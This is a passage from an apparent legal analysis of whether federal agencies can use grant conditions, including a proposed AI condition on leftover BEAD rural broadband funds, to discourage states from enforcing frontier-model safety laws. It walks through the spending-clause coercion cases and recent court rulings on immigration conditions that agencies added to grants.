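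O'Connor proposed a stricter test, taken from a brief by the National Conference of State Legislatures. A true grant condition specifies how the state should spend the money. Any other requirement is a regulation, and Congress needs a separate regulatory power to impose it. A promise not to enforce SB 53 would be a regulation, because it would not affect how California spent the grant. The test still might not save SB 53, because Congress can regulate AI companies' business as interstate commerce. O'Connor thought the Twenty-first Amendment denied Congress the power to regulate drinking ages, but no such amendment protects state control of AI companies. A state would also need the anticommandeering argument from *Murphy*, the sports-betting case.

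The majority's 1987 test was looser than O'Connor's, but it still requires the federal government to name some purpose of the grant that the condition serves, which gives states something to argue. A condition on AI laws has a plausible connection to a grant for AI research, because a federal agency could say that state duties slow down the work it is funding. The condition's connection to a grant for water treatment is far weaker than the connection between drinking and driving.

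### The Medicaid expansion

Medicaid is a joint federal and state program that pays for poor people's health care. Before the Affordable Care Act of 2010, states had to cover only certain groups, including pregnant women, children, needy families, the elderly and people with disabilities. The act required states to cover everyone under 65 with an income below 133% of the federal poverty line, starting in 2014. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering the newly eligible people through 2016, and its share would then gradually fall to 90%. A state that refused risked losing all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for groups it had covered for decades.

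Twenty-six states challenged the expansion. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), or *NFIB*, seven Supreme Court justices found it unconstitutionally coercive, in two opinions with different reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote one for himself and Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. The other was a joint dissent by Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, who disagreed with the Court's judgment on the act as a whole.

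Roberts reasoned that Congress may control how states use federal money because this ensures that the money serves the general welfare. A threat to end "other significant independent grants" is instead meant to pressure states into changing their policies. Such a threat can still be constitutional. Roberts noted that the drinking-age condition did not govern the use of highway money either, but the Court upheld it because the pressure was mild.

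Roberts then argued that the expansion was in effect a new program. Medicaid had covered particular groups of needy people, while the expansion was part of a plan for universal health insurance and had separate funding and a different benefits package. The states had agreed that Congress could "alter" or "amend" Medicaid, but he thought they could hardly have expected a change this large. Congress was therefore threatening to withhold money for the old program to make states join a new one. Since a state stood to lose more than 10% of its budget, he called the offer "a gun to the head".

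Part of his concern was accountability. Voters can hold state officials responsible for accepting a grant's conditions if the state had a real choice, but without one, state officials take the blame for a policy that federal officials wanted. If a governor stopped enforcing a frontier-model law to keep federal funding for the state's hospitals, voters who wanted the law might punish the governor for a decision made in Washington.

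The joint dissent used a simpler test, under which an offer is coercive if states "really have no choice other than to accept the package". The four dissenting justices therefore did not need to show that the expansion was a new program. They relied on the size of the loss and on the act's design. Congress had provided a federal fallback for states that declined to run an insurance exchange, but none for poor people in states that refused the Medicaid expansion. The justices concluded that Congress must have assumed no state could refuse. They also cautioned that courts should find coercion only where it is "unmistakably clear", which helps the federal government in closer cases.

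The two groups also disagreed about the remedy. The joint dissenters would have struck down the whole expansion. Roberts only barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid money from states that declined to expand. States could still accept the new money on Congress's terms. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor found no coercion, but once the Court had found a violation, they gave Roberts a majority for this narrower remedy. A state that won a similar case over an AI condition would probably keep its old grant but could still have to choose between its law and any new money.

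### Ginsburg's answer

Ginsburg, writing for herself and Sotomayor on this question, thought the case was simple because Congress was enforcing a health program's terms with that program's own money. Congress had amended Medicaid more than 50 times since 1965, once requiring states to cover millions more children and pregnant women. The 2010 act added about three pages to a 278-page statute. She asked why Congress could not repeal Medicaid and then enact a larger "Medicaid II" with the same terms. Roberts answered that repealing so large a program would be far from a formality.

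To give states notice, she argued, a condition must be clear when they receive the money, but Congress need not have foreseen it when the program began. Two 1985 cases supported her argument. In one, the Court would not let the government apply a 1978 amendment to education money New Jersey had received between 1970 and 1972. In the other, it held Kentucky to a 1970 condition when the state spent money in 1974, although the program dated from 1965. The states had four years' warning of the Medicaid expansion, and since 1965 the Medicaid statute had reserved Congress's right to alter, amend or repeal any of its provisions.

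Her most practical objection was that judges cannot measure coercion. She asked whether they should count dollars or shares of a budget, and whose budget they should use when 26 states sue together. Florida has no income tax, so it might be able to replace lost federal money more easily than other states. The real pressure on state officials might also be the fear that voters would punish them for turning down a popular grant. Arizona had stayed out of Medicaid for 16 years, which shows that refusal was once possible.

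Ginsburg noted that the expansion would raise states' Medicaid spending by only 0.8%, but Roberts persuasively replied that the cost of giving in is irrelevant to whether a threat is coercive. "Your money or your life" is coercive even if the victim is carrying one dollar. Likewise, California would save a little money if it stopped enforcing SB 53, its frontier-model law, but that would not make a threat to its Medicaid funding any less coercive. Ginsburg was more persuasive on how to measure coercion, since neither of the other opinions offered a method that a judge could apply to the next case.

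Her opinion would nevertheless support an AI condition less than it supported the Medicaid condition. She stressed that Congress had not threatened money from any other program, and that the drinking-age law raised a greater concern because it did not govern how states used their highway funds. A threat to withhold health or highway money over AI regulation would likewise not govern how states used that money.

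### The numbers

Roberts compared the federal funds at stake in the two cases as shares of a state's total budget. The joint dissenters compared them as shares of what states spend from their own revenue, which makes the percentages larger.

| | Drinking age | Medicaid expansion |
|---|---|---|
| What a refusing state could lose | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of a state's total budget (Roberts) | Less than 0.5%, for South Dakota | More than 10% |
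| South Dakota's loss as a share of its own spending (joint dissent) | Less than 1% | 28.9% |
| Loss if every state refused (joint dissent) | $614.7 million, or 0.19% of state spending | About $233 billion, or 21.86% |

The choice of denominator can change how large a grant appears. The joint dissenters wrote that Arizona received $5.6 billion in federal Medicaid money, equal to about a third of the $17 billion it spent from its own sources. Adding the Medicaid money to that $17 billion lowers the share to a quarter at most, and adding other federal grants would lower it further. A state suing over a lost grant will prefer the joint dissenters' method, and the federal government will prefer Roberts's.

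The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether threatening a state with the loss of between 0.5% and 10% of its total budget is coercive. For a state with an annual budget of $100 billion, that range is $500 million to $10 billion. Roberts expressly declined to fix a line, saying only that the Medicaid expansion was "surely beyond it". The joint dissenters mentioned that federal school aid, the largest grant after Medicaid, equaled 6.6% of state spending, but did not say whether a threat to it would be coercive. Ginsburg asked how a court could ever decide whether any such threat was coercive.

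The Court also did not decide whether judges should add up losses from different funding sources. In both cases Congress had acted through one kind of funding. Section 5(b) of the December 2025 order invites every agency to consider its own AI condition, so a state might lose 0.3% of its budget from one agency, 0.4% from another, and so on until the total became serious. Each agency could defend its condition as milder than the one in *Dole*. A state would answer that its legislature faces the combined loss when it decides whether to keep the law. That seems the better view if coercion depends on whether the state has a real choice.

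### Three readings of *NFIB*

Roberts relied on the size of the loss, the use of existing funding to force states into a new program, and the surprise to states that had joined Medicaid on different terms. He did not say whether a state must show all three to win or only one. Later courts can therefore read the case in at least three ways. The outcome for a small new grant would be the same under each reading, but the outcome for a large one could differ.

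A hypothetical state has a frontier-model law and a total budget of $100 billion. Congress offers a new $50 million grant for training AI workers only to states that do not enforce such laws. In a separate statute, it threatens to end the state's existing $12 billion health grant unless the state stops enforcing its law.

| Reading | New $50 million grant | Existing $12 billion grant |
|---|---|---|
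| Size of the loss | Not coercive, at 0.05% of the budget | Coercive, at 12% |
| Old money for a new program | Not coercive, since no old money is at risk | Coercive, if the court treats AI policy as separate from the health program |
| Surprise | No surprise, since the state knows the terms before it applies | Invalid, if the state could not have expected the condition when it joined |

Under all three readings, the state would lose on the small grant and probably win on the large one. The second reading should be easier to satisfy here than it was in 2012. Ginsburg could plausibly call the Medicaid expansion a larger version of Medicaid, but repealing an AI law could not plausibly be called an expansion of a health program.

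The readings give different results if the large grant is new. Suppose Congress offered the same state $15 billion a year for schools on condition that it gave up its AI law. The joint dissenters imagined something similar, a grant equal to everything a state spends on primary and secondary schools, conditioned on federal control of the curriculum and the school day. A state could legally refuse that grant, but its residents would then pay federal taxes for other states' schools and state taxes for their own. The $15 billion offer might well be coercive under a test based only on size. Roberts's opinion suggests it would not be, because the state would lose nothing it already had and would know the terms in advance.

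A threat to a mid-sized existing grant is harder to judge. If Congress threatened $3 billion in highway money, 3% of the state's budget, the state could show that Congress was putting existing funding at risk over an unrelated policy. But South Dakota could have shown much the same, since Congress passed the drinking-age law long after states had begun to rely on highway grants. The second reading therefore needs a minimum size for the threatened funding, and neither case establishes whether 3% is enough. The surprise reading is also weaker than it appears. If Congress announced the condition two years ahead and applied it only to future payments, Ginsburg would say that the state had enough notice. Roberts might say the same of a modest change, because he objected to a transformation that states could not have anticipated.

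The safest conclusion for a state legislature is that Congress can use small or new grants to discourage frontier-model laws if the condition is clear and has some connection to the grant. A threat to a state's Medicaid funding would probably fail. The rural broadband money and the 2025 proposals for a federal moratorium on state AI laws fall between these cases, and which case each more closely resembles depends on the details of the program.

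### The limits in the lower courts

Before 2012, courts rarely enforced these limits. Baker (2013) collects scholarship that found the *Dole* limits largely ineffective as lower courts applied them. Bagenstos (2014) writes in *Conditional Federal Spending* that the Supreme Court had mentioned coercion as a possible limit but had never struck down a statute on that ground until *NFIB*. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius*, written a month after the ruling, reported that no court had ever struck down a federal law because a condition was unrelated to its grant.

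Some commentators expected *NFIB* to change this and undo much of the federal regulation that depends on grants. Pasachoff, a legal scholar who used federal education law as her test case, argued that both those who hoped for this and those who feared it were mistaken. Rulings over the next decade mostly supported her. In *Mayhew v. Burwell* (2014), Maine wanted to drop Medicaid coverage for low-income 19- and 20-year-olds. It argued that a federal rule freezing children's eligibility was coercive because all its Medicaid funding depended on compliance. The federal appeals court in Boston rejected the argument because Maine had covered this group for years, so Congress was not forcing it into a new program. Since the same money was at risk as in *NFIB*, the ruling suggests that even a very large threat does not by itself make a condition coercive, at least for courts that follow Roberts's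 opinion.

Lack of clear notice has been a more useful argument than coercion. In 2021 Congress gave states about $195 billion in pandemic relief and forbade them to use it to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly". A federal judge in Kentucky found the offer coercive. In 2022 the appeals court for that region relied instead on the condition's vagueness and upheld an order protecting Tennessee. The appeals court in Atlanta also ruled against the condition in 2023 because states could not tell what it required. Both appeals courts heard a coercion argument but decided on notice, probably to avoid choosing a percentage at which funding becomes coercive.

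Arguments about coercion and relatedness were more successful in 2025, in suits over immigration conditions that agencies had added to grants. In September, a federal judge in Rhode Island held in *Illinois v. FEMA* that such conditions on emergency and security funding were coercive, ambiguous and insufficiently related to many of the grants. In June, another judge of the same court saw no plausible connection between immigration enforcement and money for roads and bridges. But the judges also ruled against the agencies on other grounds, including the federal law against arbitrary agency action, so these rulings are weaker evidence of how a court would treat a condition that Congress itself had written.

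According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, some lower courts have questioned whether the coercion limit applies to private recipients, because it mainly protects the division of power between Washington and the states. The clear-notice and relatedness limits seem to apply to both states and private recipients. A university or company that took federal money on the condition that it not help a state enforce its AI law might therefore be unable to claim coercion, even if the effect on the state was serious.

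*Dole* and *NFIB* both concerned conditions set by statute. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) argues that early decisions on recent attempts to influence speech and other conduct through funding overlook the difference between conditions set under legislative authority and conditions that executive officials create through other powers. This difference helps states with small grants at stake. A state would have almost no coercion argument if Congress attached an AI condition to funding equal to 0.05% of its budget, but if an agency attached the same condition without authority from Congress, the state could win without showing coercion.

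## Immigration conditions that agencies added to grants

No statute requires a state to give up its AI laws to receive a federal grant. An agency acting under the December 2025 order would have to write that condition itself, so a court would ask whether Congress had authorized it to. Judges have faced this question repeatedly since 2017, mostly because Trump's two administrations tried to use grants to make states and cities help enforce immigration law. The states and cities have won most of these cases, usually without having to prove coercion.

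### Permission from Congress

Congress holds the spending power, so an official violates the separation of powers by adding a condition to a grant, or refusing to pay it out, unless a statute authorizes doing so.

States usually make the same complaint under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that requires courts to set aside federal agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. Judges tend to prefer this claim because it lets them avoid ruling on the constitutional question.

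The act also forbids "arbitrary and capricious" action, such as relying on factors Congress did not want the agency to consider or ignoring how far states have come to depend on the money. If a state wins on this ground, the agency can often impose the same condition again with a better explanation. A state gains more by showing that the agency lacked authority, because only Congress can grant that authority.

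### The sanctuary-city cases

In January 2017 Trump ordered officials to withhold grants from sanctuary jurisdictions, meaning states, cities and counties that limit cooperation with immigration officers. The order relied on section 1373, a federal law that bars governments from restricting the sharing of immigration status with federal authorities. San Francisco had about $2 billion at stake, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Appellate court rules Trump’s sanctuary executive order is unconstitutional*.

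San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled 2–1 that the executive branch needed authorization from Congress to withhold grants. The majority relied on the order's text, which directed officials to cut off money, and rejected the government's argument that the order was a use of the "bully pulpit".

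The Justice Department tried a narrower approach with the Byrne JAG program, which Congress created in 2006 to give state and local law enforcement flexible funding. The National League of Cities' *Second Circuit Rules against Cities and States in Sanctuary Jurisdictions Case* (2020) explains that the attorney general added three conditions in 2017. Recipients had to certify that they complied with section 1373, tell federal authorities when they would release undocumented prisoners, and let immigration officers see those prisoners in jail.

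This time the department could point to the grant statute, which requires applicants to report "programmatic" information, coordinate with affected agencies and comply with "all other applicable Federal laws". In *City of Providence v. Barr* (2020), the First Circuit, which covers Rhode Island and much of New England, read these duties as concerning the grant itself. It took programmatic information to mean information about the work the grant pays for, and applicable laws to mean laws that govern recipients as grant recipients. On that reading, the statute authorized none of the three conditions.

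The Second Circuit, which covers New York, read the same words broadly in *New York v. United States Department of Justice* (2020) and upheld all three conditions. Section 1373 binds state and local governments, so the court treated it as an applicable law whether or not it related to the funded work. The court held that the reporting duty authorized the release-date condition and that the duty to coordinate authorized the jail-access condition.

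Both courts accepted that the attorney general needed permission from Congress. They disagreed about whether a general phrase in a grant statute permits a condition about matters outside the funded program. A critique on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called the Second Circuit's ruling "badly wrong". The court did read the phrase too broadly, because thousands of federal laws bind states, and under that reading the attorney general could make compliance with any of them a condition of police funding.

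By December 2020 the First, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits had ruled against the conditions and only the Second Circuit had upheld them, according to the State of New York's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2020). The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement because the case ended after the change of administration in 2021.

New York therefore has the least favorable home circuit of the three states with frontier-model laws. But the Second Circuit's ruling would support an AI condition less than it supported the immigration conditions. The Justice Department could cite a federal statute, section 1373, as an applicable law. No federal statute forbids the RAISE Act, and an executive order addressed to federal agencies is not a law that New York can violate. New York can also sue elsewhere alongside other states, as it did in 2025.

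### The 2025 and 2026 rulings

In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told all recipients of his department's funding in a letter that they had to cooperate with immigration enforcement. The department began adding this requirement to its grant agreements, and staff reportedly told some state officials to sign quickly or put all their transport funding at risk. Twenty states, including California, New York and Illinois, sued in Rhode Island before signing.

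Chief Judge John McConnell ruled for the states in *California v. United States Department of Transportation* (2025). The department had cited the broad goals in its governing statute, such as economic growth and security, as authority for the immigration condition. McConnell held that these goals did not authorize it. He also held that the catch-all clauses that follow lists of specific terms in some transport statutes cannot support a condition "utterly unrelated" to the listed terms or to the program's goals. He found the condition arbitrary and unconstitutional as well.

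The department mainly argued that its clause only required states to obey existing law. McConnell replied that federal law does not require states to cooperate with civil immigration enforcement. An agency that described an AI condition as compliance with federal policy would face the same objection, because SB 53 is lawful unless a valid federal law displaces it.

The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on January 2 but never pursued it, according to *DOJ Abandons Appeal Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions* in ENR, a construction trade publication. ENR calls the limits "settled law". That is true for the transport clause, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and other agencies can still try to impose similar conditions.

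*County of King v. Turner (2026)* carries more weight because an appeals court decided it. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies challenged conditions that the transport and housing departments had placed on billions of dollars in grants. The housing conditions, which applied to a homelessness program, barred recipients from using the money to promote "gender ideology", elective abortion or illegal immigration, and required them to check people's immigration status through a federal database or an approved equivalent. On August 25, 2026, the Ninth Circuit largely upheld an injunction against the conditions.

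The government relied on a clause that lets the housing secretary set other terms to carry out the program "in an effective and efficient manner". The clause follows seven specific requirements, such as reporting progress and keeping homeless children in school. Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for the majority, read it in light of that list and reasoned that it covers terms that help the program work. She added that Congress would not have written seven narrow requirements if the eighth let the secretary require anything.

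Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He argued that Congress chose flexible words, so the executive should decide what is effective, and that spending on unrelated causes leaves less money for housing. This is a serious argument about how recipients use grant money, but it would do little to support an AI condition, because California's enforcement of SB 53 does not divert money from homeless shelters.

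The Ninth Circuit sided with the government on one point, allowing agencies to require that recipients not discriminate in the programs the grants fund, because a civil rights statute authorizes that condition. But the agencies could not extend the condition to a city's other activities.

The table gives the position of the main immigration cases in December 2026.

| Grants and money at stake | Plaintiffs | Ruling | Status |
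|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, billions of dollars | 20 states | Clause removed from all the department's grants; enforcement against the plaintiffs permanently barred (November 2025) | Appeal abandoned |
| Homeland security and emergencies, hundreds of millions a year | 20 states and D.C. | Conditions unlawful (September 2025) | Court enforced its judgment in November 2026 |
| Policing, crime prevention and juvenile justice, millions of dollars | 22 states | Conditions removed and permanently barred (November 2026) | Appeal period runs to early January 2027 |
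| Homelessness and transport, billions of dollars | 31 local governments | Conditions blocked while the case continues (June 2025) | Largely upheld in August 2026 |

McConnell also presided over the policing case, as Pencek (2026) reported in *Delaware, Maryland win fight over federal safety grants*. New Jersey and 21 other states brought the case over grants that pay for police equipment and mental health programs, among other things, according to Knapp (2026) in *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement*.

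The closest parallel to an AI condition is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's attempt to make anti-terrorism grants depend on states and local governments changing their election rules. A judge ruled on September 28, 2026, that the agency had no "authority to extract unfunded reforms from states in exchange for grants" (quoted in Knutson, 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump’s bid to cut states’ anti-terror funds*). If an agency required Illinois to stop enforcing SB 315 as a condition of a grant, it would likewise be using the grant to change a state policy that the grant does not fund.

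The government also chose not to defend the transport department's immigration clause in its *County of King* appeal, so it has twice declined to argue for that clause before an appeals court. The most likely reason is that it expected to lose, though giving up an appeal also avoids a precedent that would bind judges in several states.

Losing in court in 2025 did not stop the Department of Homeland Security from putting nearly identical immigration conditions on its 2026 grants, according to *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The states had to return to court, and on November 9 the judge enforced the earlier judgment.

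### When a state can sue

Agencies often argue that a state has sued too early. The transport department claimed that its action would not be final until a state had signed an agreement and then lost money or had to wait for it. McConnell disagreed, ruling that the department had made its final decision when it put the clause in every agreement, and that each state already had to choose between accepting a condition it thought unlawful and giving up billions of dollars.

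To sue, a state still needs a particular grant whose conditions it can challenge. In June 2026 a California judge was inclined to protect a group of cities because they had shown harm from conditions on grants they had applied for, according to Law360's *Calif., Ore. Cities Likely To Win Block On Federal Grant Limits*. The December 2025 order alone would probably not be enough, because its section 5(b) tells agencies to determine whether they may impose a condition, whereas the 2017 order told officials to withhold money from sanctuary jurisdictions. California could sue once an agency put an AI clause in a funding notice or grant agreement that applied to the state.

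An agency might leave nothing in writing. Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts* reported that in September 2026, First Circuit judges suggested the administration had tried to avoid review by issuing no written guidance before it began closing federal programs. If officials quietly marked down California's grant applications because of SB 53, the state would have to prove the reason from circumstantial evidence.

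### Which court can hear the case

The Tucker Act sends contract claims for money against the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that can award money but generally cannot strike down an agency's policy. If a grant agreement is a contract, a state that sues over it in a federal district court may have chosen the wrong court.

In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court accepted this argument at an early stage. The department had ended teacher-training grants, and a district judge had ordered it to keep paying. The justices suspended the order because the Administrative Procedure Act does not let district courts "enforce a contractual obligation to pay money". In August 2025, in a case about health research, they assigned challenges to grant terminations and challenges to the policies behind them to different courts. They suspended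 the part of the judgment that restored the grants but left in place the part against the policies.

McConnell thought the Tucker Act did not apply to the transport clause. The states had signed no agreement containing it, so there was no contract to enforce, and they wanted him to remove a condition rather than award damages. In *King County v. Turner*, the trial judge in Seattle also kept the case after considering where the plaintiffs' rights came from and what relief they wanted.

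The argument is stronger once an agency has ended a grant. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed an injunction for researchers who had received form termination letters, because theirs was essentially a contract claim. In August, another appeals court blocked a mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants but said it could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

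District courts can sometimes restore terminated grants. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal against decisions restoring roughly a billion dollars in University of California research grants. However, declining to hear an appeal does not set a precedent.

A state should therefore challenge an AI clause before it signs the grant agreement. If Illinois signed, enforced SB 315 anyway and lost the grant, the government could argue that the dispute is over a breach of contract. Illinois might then need one suit to challenge the policy and another to recover the money.

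An agency could also end a grant instead of adding a condition to it. Federal grant rules let agencies terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states*, Rowe (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge stopped the White House budget office from using this provision to cut states' grants retroactively. The ruling helps states with existing grants more than states applying for new ones.

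### States that did not sue

A judge who finds a condition unlawful may protect only the governments that sued. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld San Francisco's win but vacated a nationwide injunction because the evidence concerned only the Bay Area plaintiffs (ABA Journal, *9th Circuit rejects government’s argument*). In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court went further and held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting everyone.

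The Court left open whether judges may still vacate an agency's action, which cancels it for everyone. McConnell's injunction protects the 20 states that sued, but he also vacated the clause in all the department's grant agreements. Kaplan Kirsch's *Federal District Court Invalidates “Immigration Enforcement Condition” on Transportation Grants Nationwide* (2025) noted that this benefited recipients that had stayed out of the case too. If the Supreme Court later limits vacatur as well, each state will have to bring its own suit or join another's.

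Local governments are already challenging grant conditions in court. Eight of them started the King County case in May 2025, and San Francisco now has 74 co-plaintiffs, according to the city's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties*. Shoreline, Washington, filed its own suit in April 2026 over diversity and gender conditions on a transport grant. It won a preliminary injunction in an order that also covered *Seattle v. Trump* (2026).

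California, New York and Illinois can sue together over an AI condition, so this limit would hardly affect them. It matters more to a fourth state considering a frontier-model law. If that state's attorney general supports the administration and will not sue, its legislature may have to assume the condition is enforceable.

### An AI condition in court

To get an injunction, a state would have to show that an AI clause applied to a grant it held or had applied for, that the grant statute probably did not authorize the clause, and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. The last is easier to show than it sounds, because courts have repeatedly accepted that being forced to choose between an unlawful condition and vital funding counts as such harm.

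The agency's statutory authority would matter most. If a highway or homelessness agency conditioned grants on a promise not to enforce SB 53, it would probably lose in court under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. An agency that funds AI research could more easily relate the condition to its grants, but it would still need a statute that authorized the condition.

In competitive grants, agencies can favor some applicants, which a state would find harder to challenge than a flat ban on funding. In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department give extra points in a police-hiring competition to applicants that focused on illegal immigration or promised to cooperate with federal immigration authorities. Applicants could compete without doing either. In *County of King*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished *Barr* because Congress had expressly left a gap for the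 agency to fill there. An agency with similarly wide discretion could give extra points to states without frontier-model laws, though the preference would still need some connection to the program.

States should also watch for clauses that don't mention AI. Some housing grants in *County of King* were governed by "all current executive orders", wording broad enough to include the December 2025 order. The government called this wording informational but did not properly defend it on appeal, so the court left the injunction against it in place.

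A state that sues promptly faces less pressure from delay than might be expected. McConnell issued a preliminary injunction 56 days after Duffy's letter, and the trial judge in the King County case issued one a month after the first plaintiffs sued. Those plaintiffs kept their protection through an appeal that lasted nearly 15 months. King County says the case has allowed it to receive close to $165 million in grants.

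But a state that gives in during those first weeks could lose much more time, because the non-enforcement promise in section 5(b) lasts as long as the grant. A three-year grant signed in 2027 could suspend enforcement until 2030. In California, whistleblowers could still sue under SB 53, because their right to sue does not depend on the attorney general. The state could also sue to escape the promise, but it would be disputing a contract it had signed.

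Legislators may also respond to a grant condition before a court rules on it. California lawmakers will probably consider Newsom's stronger safety proposals in 2027. If an agency announced an AI condition that spring, lawmakers might have to vote on the proposals while the state's lawyers were still seeking an injunction. They could drop or weaken the proposals to protect the budget, and a summer ruling against the condition would not reverse that decision.

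## The rural broadband program and its proposed AI condition

BEAD is the only grant program the December 2025 order names. An agency would find it hard to attach new terms to BEAD because Congress fixed each state's share by formula. But Congress also sharply limited lawsuits over the program, which could protect even an unlawful condition. As of December 2026, no AI condition on BEAD money binds any state.

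### How Congress divided the money

The program pays to connect homes and businesses that lack adequate internet. A location counts as unserved if it lacks broadband that reliably reaches 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. *Grants for broadband deployment*, the statute in the U.S. Code, gives each state an initial $100 million. NTIA then allocates 10% of the program's $42.45 billion according to each state's share of unserved locations in areas that are costly to reach, and the rest according to its share of all unserved locations.

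A state with 3% of the costly locations and 2% of all unserved locations would get its $100 million, about $127 million for the costly areas, and about $658 million from the remaining funds. The total would be roughly $885 million before administrative costs, and the state's laws don't affect the calculation.

To receive the money, a state submits an initial proposal and then a final one. NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, carries out the act's purposes and is on the statute's list of permitted uses. Most of the permitted uses are building networks, connecting places such as schools and libraries, mapping, wiring apartment buildings and helping people get online, for example by providing devices. The last is any use the head of NTIA determines is necessary to facilitate the program's goals. Congress therefore expected some states to have money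 left after construction and gave them other ways to spend it. If a state has not used its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must give the rest to other states under the formula.

### Where the $21 billion came from

Under President Joe Biden, NTIA favored fiber-optic cable, which is fast but expensive to lay in remote areas. The Trump administration changed this policy on June 6, 2025, with NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025). As McGrail (2026) explains in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, the agency voided the final proposals it had already approved, made states rerun their bidding and let satellite and fixed wireless companies compete on more equal terms. It also withdrew approval for uses other than construction, such as digital literacy classes.

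Construction became much cheaper. By September 2026, BEAD was due to reach about 3.79 million locations for $18.2 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast, or about $4,800 each. NTIA expected about $21 billion to remain.

States and the administration disagree about who is entitled to the program's leftover money. NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, has said that "these dollars belong to the American people" (reported by Fierce Network). In December 2025, 164 state legislators asked Commerce to release the money to the states, and called spending on things other than construction "central to BEAD's mission" (quoted in Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*). House Energy and Commerce Democrats, who consider the proposed AI condition illegal, concede that the sum is "much higher today than originally anticipated". This helps the administration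 a little, since Congress did not plan for half the program's budget to be left over. But the statute already requires unspent money to go to other states.

### NTIA's guidance in 2026

On March 6, days before the order's deadline for a notice on the leftover money, Roth said NTIA needed more time to review comments. The agency held listening sessions that spring, where participants discussed digital literacy, devices and affordability, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). On June 30, Roth told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). By late August, NTIA had approved every final plan, according to Hearn's *NTIA Roth's Celebrates Major Policy Victory* (2026).

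The September 3 guidance opened another round of construction. States may use some of the leftover money for unserved locations that last year's bidding missed, often because the federal maps were wrong or a company had defaulted under another program. NTIA will cap each state's spending based on the state's number of new locations and its average cost per location so far.

NTIA put off all other uses of the money until it knows what this round will cost. States and challengers have up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, states have 90 days for bidding, and NTIA has 90 more to approve the results. If everyone takes the full time, the round will end in early June 2027. NTIA has postponed the AI condition but has not dropped it. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that the later guidance will still have to specify which states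 lose access over "onerous" AI laws.

The delay may also shrink the fund. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the new round could cover up to a million locations and cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. That would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion subject to the AI condition. An NTIA slide deck tentatively counted only 477,000 locations, which would leave more money.

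States without AI laws are waiting too. Keith reported that six senators, including two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, wrote to Commerce and NTIA on September 30 asking for the overdue guidance. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state accepted $1.4 billion for construction in November while disputing terms that threatened its net neutrality law. Those terms concern telecommunications rules and do not mention frontier-model laws.

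NTIA has not issued an AI condition, so there is no binding text for states to follow or courts to interpret. The closest text is the instruction to Commerce in the Federal Register, which requires the notice to make states with listed laws "ineligible for non-deployment funds".

Unlike section 5(b), this instruction does not let a state keep the money by promising not to enforce its law. A listed state might have to repeal the law or persuade Commerce to remove it from the list.

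NTIA would probably have to send the notice to Congress first. Route Fifty's *BEAD changes broke the law, federal watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found the agency should have done so with the 2025 restructuring, because the changes substantially affected the rights and obligations of outside parties. An AI condition would affect the rights of states at least as much. But the restructuring went ahead anyway, and the requirement may not help a state in court, since most courts have read the Congressional Review Act, which imposes it, as barring suits over violations.

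### Does the statute allow an AI condition?

The order relies on the provisions about approving plans and using funds. The government could argue that Congress wanted people to have access to fast networks and to use them. AI services give people a reason to pay for a fast connection. If state laws make those services harder to offer, the networks become less valuable, and NTIA may consider that when deciding what is in the public interest. The statute also lets the agency issue guidance "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the program. Roth has made a similar argument about regulation of internet providers, saying that untested state rules could "undermine the success" of broadband projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arielle Roth Says NTIA Won't Allow State Rules to Undermine BEAD Success* (2026).

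McGrail thinks the states have the better reading. He is a lawyer at an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he has a side in this dispute. But he argues from the statute's text that NTIA has to judge the proposed use of the money. If California proposes to buy laptops for poor households, the agency can ask whether that is a good use of BEAD funds, and SB 53 is irrelevant to that question. If NTIA could withhold a state's share because of an unrelated law, it could override the formula that Congress wrote. McGrail adds that the government's theory has no obvious limit, since it would also let NTIA punish states for regulating cryptocurrency services, which need broadband too.

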